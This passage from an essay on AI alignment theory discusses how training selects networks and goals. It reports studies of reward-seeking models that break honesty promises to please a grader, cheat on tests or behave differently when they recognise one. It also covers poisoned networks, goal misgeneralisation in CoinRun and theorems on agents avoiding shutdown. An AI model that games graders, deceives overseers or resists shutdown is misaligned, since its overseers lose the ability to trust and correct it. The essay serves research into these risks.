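Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes for larger networks, including Pythia 31M, a small language model. They put the chance that random initial parameters give a network that makes almost exactly the same predictions as Pythia 31M at about one in 10^360,000,000, which they compare to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

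This fraction is far smaller than the one in 10⁸⁰ for a gene, yet developers trained the model with ordinary methods. Training probably didn't have to find this particular model, because another run might have given one that is just as good but makes noticeably different predictions. To measure how far training narrowed the possibilities, we would need the volume of all the networks that predict text this well, which is presumably much larger than the volume of those that make nearly the same predictions as this one.

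The number is also rough, because measuring such a region in random directions is like measuring a needle from its middle, where hardly any direction runs along its length. The simplest version of the method almost always gives an estimate that is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often in directions where changes matter less, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true value.

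They are more interested in comparing networks. A poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million parameters ended up with a smaller volume than an ordinary one, as Huang and colleagues had found. But its volume was larger for much of training, and fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

Scherlis and Belrose call the idea that volume largely determines what training finds the volume hypothesis. In its strongest form, P_OPT equals P_B, which they think is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training picks between separate regions in proportion to volume, but not between points within a region. They also suggest that optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter, often generalise worse than plain SGD because they partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions.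 If so, changing the optimiser could change which solutions are likely even though the design space stays the same.

Belrose, who had said that counting arguments are no evidence for AI doom, hopes with Scherlis that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, because a network with hidden extra behaviour might take up less volume than an honest one. So far they have tested the method on overfitting, because an overfitted network is much easier to produce on purpose than a convincing schemer.

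### Good networks out of reach

Training can miss good networks as well as bad ones because they occupy a small volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on all 60,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits and others on only 600 of them. The networks trained on all the images also fit the 600, and they did far better on new digits than the networks trained on the 600 alone. But training on the 600 alone never found such a network. Among the networks that fit those 600 images, the better ones occupy a much smaller volume.

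More data almost always shrink the region around a network, because a change of parameters can then cause an error in more ways. The regions around poor networks shrink faster, so the regions around better networks become relatively large and training starts to reach them. Fan and colleagues also report two kinds of task, a spiral like Huang's and arithmetic with remainders, where training ended in smaller regions than the alternatives they tried. This may be because there are very many small regions of the same kind, but it shows that the volume of a single region doesn't always predict where training ends.

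Solutions that occupy a large volume are not necessarily good. Training tends to find whatever is common among the networks that fit the data. Developers improve the result by adding data that the common bad solutions get wrong, which works only if they can find such data.

### Going right or getting the coin

All these experiments tested networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A network can pass such a test and still follow a rule that its developers didn't intend.

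CoinRun, the video game that came up in the dispute over scheming, is an example. The player has to get past enemies to reach a coin, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agents were still good at getting past the enemies but often missed the coin and went to the end of the level.

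"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training game, so the data couldn't favour either, and the choice depended on the inductive bias of the network and optimiser. A likely reason the agents learned to go right is that it is simpler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found, in a small grid world, that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies that miss out on a lot of reward to more complex ones that miss less. In CoinRun, going right missed no reward during training, so a more complex policy couldn't have earned more.

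Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to correct this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a different change. Agents whose training coins were scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to go for coins anywhere in the level, although a rule of looking only in that fifth would have fitted the training games equally well.

The experiment therefore gives some support to each side of the dispute over AI goals. Agents that did everything right in training had learned the wrong goal, as pessimists fear. But a little more variety in training fixed this, even though it ruled out only a tiny part of the space of wrong goals.

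CoinRun also shows how goals could be measured. The relevant quantity is again P_OPT, with f defined by what the agent does when the coin has moved. Researchers can estimate it by training agents and then moving the coin. The equivalent test for a schemer would be a situation in which it believes it can safely take power, which is much harder to set up than a new video game level.

### Pleasing the grader

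Developers of language models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what the model does. In this training, what the grader rewards is nearly always what the developers intend, just as the coin was at the right-hand end. A *reward-seeker* is a model that represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated grader preferences from user preferences by changing what models believe. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader likes a certain coding style and that users like the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it was told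 the grader likes, the model sides with the grader over users.

The documents have to put the authorities' wishes in conflict, because in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often assumed that the others wanted it too. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

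They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union regulations on coding style changed comparatively little.

In another test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

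This is direct evidence about a sampling process, which a count of possible goals couldn't provide. But it comes from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues claim the result only for the kinds of task they tested. The trend also varied among those tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

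Even the o3 result doesn't show whether a reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, because the measurement was designed to cover both. This is the most important question for scheming, since Carlsmith lists the two as separate kinds of AI, and only the second is a schemer.

Reward-seeking may also be harder to fix than the CoinRun failure. An agent that always goes right loses reward when the coin is moved, so training can correct it, but a competent reward-seeker works out how the new situation will be graded and still gets the reward.

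### Which habits spread

Several recent studies ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequencies. In its simplest form, where successful attempts are copied exactly, it is

change in a trait's share = Cov(w, z) / (average w),

where z is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the others, w is how strongly training reinforces an attempt, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait get more reinforcement on average. The trait spreads in that case even if nobody meant to reward it.

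Suppose a model guesses what the grader will check in half of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, and training makes the model imitate only its successes. The covariance between guessing and success is 0.05. Dividing this by the average success rate of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of attempts that involve guessing rises from 50% to 60%. Each round of training multiplies the odds of guessing by 1.5. If the model had started by guessing in only one attempt in a million, it would be guessing in most attempts after 35 rounds.

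A low starting share therefore does little to stop a trait that has a steady advantage, but the trait has to appear before training can reinforce it. A habit that initially appears in one attempt in 10³⁰ will almost certainly not appear in a billion attempts, just as RNA shapes that mutation hardly ever produces don't get the chance to spread. Training could still strengthen parts of the habit that are more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this dependence on the starting model, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

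Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) applies similar reasoning to motives. In the model, a motive gains influence over an AI to the extent that it produces behaviour that training reinforces. Training therefore reinforces reward-seekers, schemers and honest AIs equally wherever they behave alike, so the outcome depends on how common each motive is initially and on cases where the AIs' behaviour differs.

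Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure such pressures. It aims to use measurements to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. For example, *Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and gives a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at the start.

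Using the same made-up numbers, suppose developers spread 100 rounds of training evenly over ten environments. A strategy that works in only one environment is reinforced in ten rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 58, while a strategy that works in all ten is reinforced in all 100 rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 4 × 10¹⁷.

But doing what the user asked also works nearly everywhere, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only if the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted often enough, as when a model can pass a test by cheating. Variety helped in CoinRun because the new games punished the wrong goal. With careless graders, more variety could reinforce the wrong goal.

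### Why models differ

Finished models also differ in how often they cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

There are presumably a great many ways to cheat on a given test, and they are the same for every model, so a cheating rate predicted from their number would also be the same for every model. The differences in actual cheating rates must come from how developers built and trained the models.

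We can't tell from the rates which part of the process was responsible, because the models differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and safety training. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one at a time, as Mingard and colleagues did with initial weights. Højmark and colleagues made a comparison of this kind between the open model gpt-oss-120b and a version with extra training in cheating on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average in the original and by 86 points in the version with extra training.

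Each cheating rate also describes a single finished model. Testing that model more often doesn't measure the others that the same training could have produced from a different random start. Mingard and colleagues could estimate P_OPT because they trained a small network a million times, which nobody can afford to do with a leading language model. Models can also recognize tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other situations. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

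## Conclusions that hold under many measures

Sometimes we can make a forecast without settling which probability measure is right. In the cube factory, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most a tenth of a foot is 1/10 under indifference about length, 1/100 under indifference about area, and 1/1,000 under indifference about volume. Such a cube is unlikely under all three, so for many purposes we don't have to choose between them.

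Defenders of counting arguments think the same is true of AI goals. In the thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a commenter agreed that a count always needs some measure, but held that AIs end up with values different from ours "for all measures that seem reasonable". A commenter on the May 2026 post about Bertrand's puzzle returned to the example of the AI that builds anime cat-girls. If an idealized AI's goal were drawn at random, with more weight on goals with shorter descriptions, the commenter would bet at odds of almost a million to one that it wouldn't be cat-girls. The commenter thought that cat-girls, like friendly goals, would be likely only if someone built a lot of specific information into the measure.

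### Most measures or every measure

The commenter had claimed that *almost* no way of describing goals gives the friendly ones a large share. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The claim compares the sizes of two sets of measures, so it needs a measure over measures, which raises the original problem again.

In the cube factory, the share of measures that support a conclusion depends heavily on how we label the measures. Spreading probability evenly over the side raised to the power k gives a different measure for each k. Suppose k can be anything from 0.1 to 10. A side of at most half a foot is less likely than not whenever k is above 1. If we treat all values of k as equally likely, this is true for 91% of the measures. But we could label the same measures by 1/k, which also runs from 0.1 to 10. If we treat all values of 1/k as equally likely, it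 is true for only 9%.

This problem disappears if a conclusion holds for every measure in some set, because then nobody has to weigh the measures against each other. But the set has to include the measure that describes the actual process. Otherwise the conclusion can hold for every measure in the set and still be wrong about the process.

This is a serious difficulty for the defence. Developers train AIs on a huge amount of specific information, much of it about what people want, so the measure that describes training may well be one of those the defence leaves out. Leaving out measures that contain a lot of specific information seems fair when we know nothing about the process, but we do know this much about training. In the first thread, a reader asked why the defender's reasoning wouldn't also rule out things that deep learning already does. For example, AI assistants can follow instructions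 in other languages even though they learned to follow instructions from English data.

### A limit on how much a process favours anything

We can make the defence exact by choosing one reference measure, such as equal weight on every design, and limiting how far the real process departs from it. If the process gives no region a probability greater than C times its reference size, then a target of reference size m has a probability of at most C × m. For example, if the target is one billionth of the space and C is 1,000, the probability of hitting it is at most one in a million.

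This bound covers every process within the limit, so we don't need to know which one is real, or anything about the target except its size. A car factory exceeds the limit for any modest C, because it makes working cars far more likely than other arrangements of the same parts. To use the bound, we need evidence that training doesn't do the same for the goals we care about.

That evidence depends on the reference measure. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment with odd and even digits, only about one in 10²⁵ of the functions that fit the training data made three or fewer mistakes on the new images. The trained networks averaged 1.88 mistakes, so at most 47% of them made four or more, and at least 53% made three or fewer. This means that C was more than 10²⁴ relative to equal weight on functions, which makes the limit too loose to be useful for most purposes.

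Random parameters were a much better reference because they usually matched training to within a factor of ten on the common functions. If C were 10 for every region, a behaviour found in one in a million random networks would appear in at most one in 100,000 trained ones. But the experiment couldn't establish this limit for very rare functions.

### What a rare target costs in bits

A second bound applies even if the process favours some designs enormously. It uses the process's average departure from the reference measure. If the process produces design x with probability P(x), and the reference measure gives it weight Q(x), then log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) is the number of times the process has doubled that design's chances. Averaging this over the designs the process produces gives the divergence from Q, measured in bits:

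D = sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The climbing process on three-digit strings always produces 111, which has a reference weight of 1/8. The process's divergence from the reference measure is therefore log₂ 8, or 3 bits. For thousand-digit strings, it is 1,000 bits.

Now suppose that a target has a reference size of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and we want a process to hit it with probability 0.9. The cheapest way is to multiply the weight of every design in the target by one factor and the weight of every other design by another. (Uneven changes inside or outside the target only add further divergence, which can't be negative.) The target's total weight has to rise from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 0.9, which is 999.85 doublings. The weight of everything else falls from almost 1 to 0.1, which is −3.32 doublings. The process ends in the target 90% of the time, so the average is

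0.9 × 999.85 + 0.1 × (−3.32) ≈ 899.5 bits.

A process needs at least p × log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)) bits of information to reach a target of size m with probability p. For a 90% chance of reaching it, p is 0.9.

A computer normally stores a character of English text in 8 bits, so 899.5 bits would fit in about 112 characters. The number of bits needed is small because it grows with the logarithm of the target's rarity. The commenter on the May 2026 post made up a chance of one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. Raising that to 50% takes about 16,600 bits, or roughly a page of text.

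The rarity of a target therefore determines how much selection a process needs, and even an extremely rare target may not need much. But the selection has to favor that target. The climbing process departs from a uniform draw by 1,000 bits, but it will never produce a string of a thousand 0s. Likewise, a huge training set could make an AI excellent at programming without making it any more likely to accept correction.

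The bits also don't all have to come from the data. In the addition experiment, getting 992 problems right narrows down the possible functions by about 14,000 bits. Among the functions that remain, those that get more than half of the new problems right are so rare that a process that nearly always finds one needs about 600 million more bits. These have to come from the bias of the network and the optimiser towards some solutions. Whether the same bias helps or hurts with friendly goals has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be worked out from the size of the target.

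### Six ways to assign three rewards

Some of the most careful work on what "most goals" imply is about power. Alex Turner proved theorems about which actions are best for most possible rewards. He later objected to counting functions instead of parameterizations.

Suppose an agent can take one action that leads to outcome a, or another that lets it choose between b and c. The outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possibilities:

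| Reward for a | Reward for b | Reward for c | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | the one that leads to a |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | the one that leads to a |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | the one that keeps b and c open |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | the one that keeps b and c open |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | the one that keeps b and c open |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | the one that keeps b and c open |

The second action is better in four of the six cases, whatever the three rewards are, as long as they all differ. Whenever a has the highest reward, swapping its reward with either b's or c's gives a case where the second action is better.

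*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of this for agents that collect rewards as they move between a finite number of states. Roughly, if the options one action leaves open include a copy of those another leaves open, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is a single state that an agent can't leave, whereas an agent that keeps running can usually end up in many different states. For most rearrangements, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown if it can.

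The agents in the theorems have no human drives, so the theorems are a good answer to critics who had suggested that people worry about power-seeking AI only because they imagine it as human. But Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can do on average across many possible rewards, and more power isn't always worth seeking. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a position with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. Moving to the more powerful position is a detour and is the best choice for only a third of random reward functions.

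"Most" here gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward. If designers give outcome a the highest reward nine times in ten, the first action is better nine times in ten, even though it is worse in four of the table's six rows.

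The bounds show that a little information can be enough to break this symmetry. If shutdown is one of 1,000 possible outcomes, it has the highest reward in one in 1,000 of the rearrangements. Making it the highest 90% of the time takes 8.5 bits of information. In reality, specifying what we want may be much harder than choosing from a list, and Turner and colleagues warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to write.

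### Agents that can change direction

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its parameters can switch its choice from the first set to the second. The parameters can be rewards or anything else that affects its decisions. If each setting that leads to the first set has n rearrangements that lead to the second, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second. In the example with three rewards, n is 2.

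This doesn't apply to a decision-maker that always chooses a, whatever its parameters, because it isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, which never learned to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards for things in other rooms couldn't have changed its behaviour, because it never reached them. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that work for many tasks. This seems right, but developers can also point such methods at harmless tasks.

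In the same game, the conclusion depends on what the parameters describe. At the start, the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. If each action has its own reward, four fifths of the rearrangements of those rewards favour something other than going down. If the rewards belong to final outcomes instead, most rearrangements favour going down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find retargeting over outcomes both more worrying and more useful than retargeting over actions.

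Turner later judged both papers harshly. In a footnote to the 2024 memo that criticized arguments for scheming, Turner claims to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites the two papers as examples. Turner also expresses regret in the memo for spending thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking, and blames this on the mistaken assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. In the most useful modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the network may end up pursuing something other than reward, or nothing in particular.

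The theorems are still true, and they are relevant to an agent that chooses the best plan for a reward we know nothing about. Turner questions whether trained AIs are like that. The 2022 paper already mentioned this doubt in a footnote, so his later verdict is less of a reversal than it sounds.

### An agent with random desires

Philosophers have since examined the idea behind the theorems, Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals. The usual examples are survival, resources and keeping one's present goals. Thorstad questions what we can learn from the theorems about the danger from AI in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

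In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires. How well each way the world could turn out would satisfy Sia has the same expected value, is distributed symmetrically around that value, and is independent of how well the others would. Gallow proves that in any single choice, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.

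This does not refute Bostrom's claim. With three random rewards, a is as likely to beat b as to lose to it, and likewise for c. Yet the action that leaves b and c open wins two times out of three, because a has to beat both. A commenter on a draft of the paper similarly pointed out that any two plans could be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all of the best plans start by improving technology.

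Gallow finds three biases, including one toward acts that leave less to chance, at least if Sia's desires follow a bell-shaped distribution. Another is toward acts that lead to more choices later. For example, if a game offers five prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one, Sia will usually skip the first, since it is the best of the five only a fifth of the time.

The third bias is towards Sia keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Sia might also care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be the one Sia likes best, it keeps its desires two times out of three, as in the table of rewards. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem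 for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

These biases support fears of catastrophe less than they may seem to. An agent can prefer to have more choices without preferring to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to follow any of them, it will probably play.

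Gallow also points out that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either. Gallow recommends careful empirical work to find out what AIs will want.

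In a discussion of the draft, Gallow said that the paper's probability distribution over desires was the place to object, and asked anyone who objected which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to people who say that most goals lead to power-seeking, since they need a distribution too, but less of one to someone who thinks the answer depends on how developers train the AI.

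### Where random agents agree

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closest to making the "all reasonable measures" defence precise. Tarsney looks for conclusions that hold under every distribution over an agent's goals that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged. Every range of utilities with positive volume must have positive probability. The agent must almost certainly care which outcome happens.

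Some conclusions hold under all of these distributions. Tarsney treats an option as the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent could bring about. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent that breaks ties at random is more likely to choose the larger option. If the larger option extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger one.

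Survival is roughly a case of this. A dead agent has no choices left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Gallow would disagree, because Sia may care whether a result came about through its own death or its own inaction. If outcomes are described in that much detail, dying and surviving never lead to the same one, so neither option includes the other. The two papers therefore differ partly over how to describe the possibilities.

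Most real choices involve trade-offs, and the agreement does not extend to them. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible options by power predicts the choices of random agents under every one of these distributions. A version of the proof with four outcomes illustrates this with two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each.

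An agent that is easy to please might give one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1. Its expected utility is 1 from option A, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 5/6 from option B. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 from option A and 1/2 from option B. Neither pattern favours any particular outcome in advance, so a distribution that meets all three conditions can put almost all its probability on either kind of agent. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind is more common.

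There is agreement again about absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than that, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the results could be informative about superhuman AIs with a good chance of taking complete control. They would be much less informative about AIs in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people face many limits.

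All the distributions in Tarsney's paper are symmetric between outcomes, so they leave out any process that makes some outcomes more attractive to the agent than others. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be random or close to it. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking. That is reasonable only if nobody has tried to shape the preferences. Developers who train an AI to accept shutdown are trying to make the dislike more common than the liking, and using a symmetric distribution means assuming that they fail.
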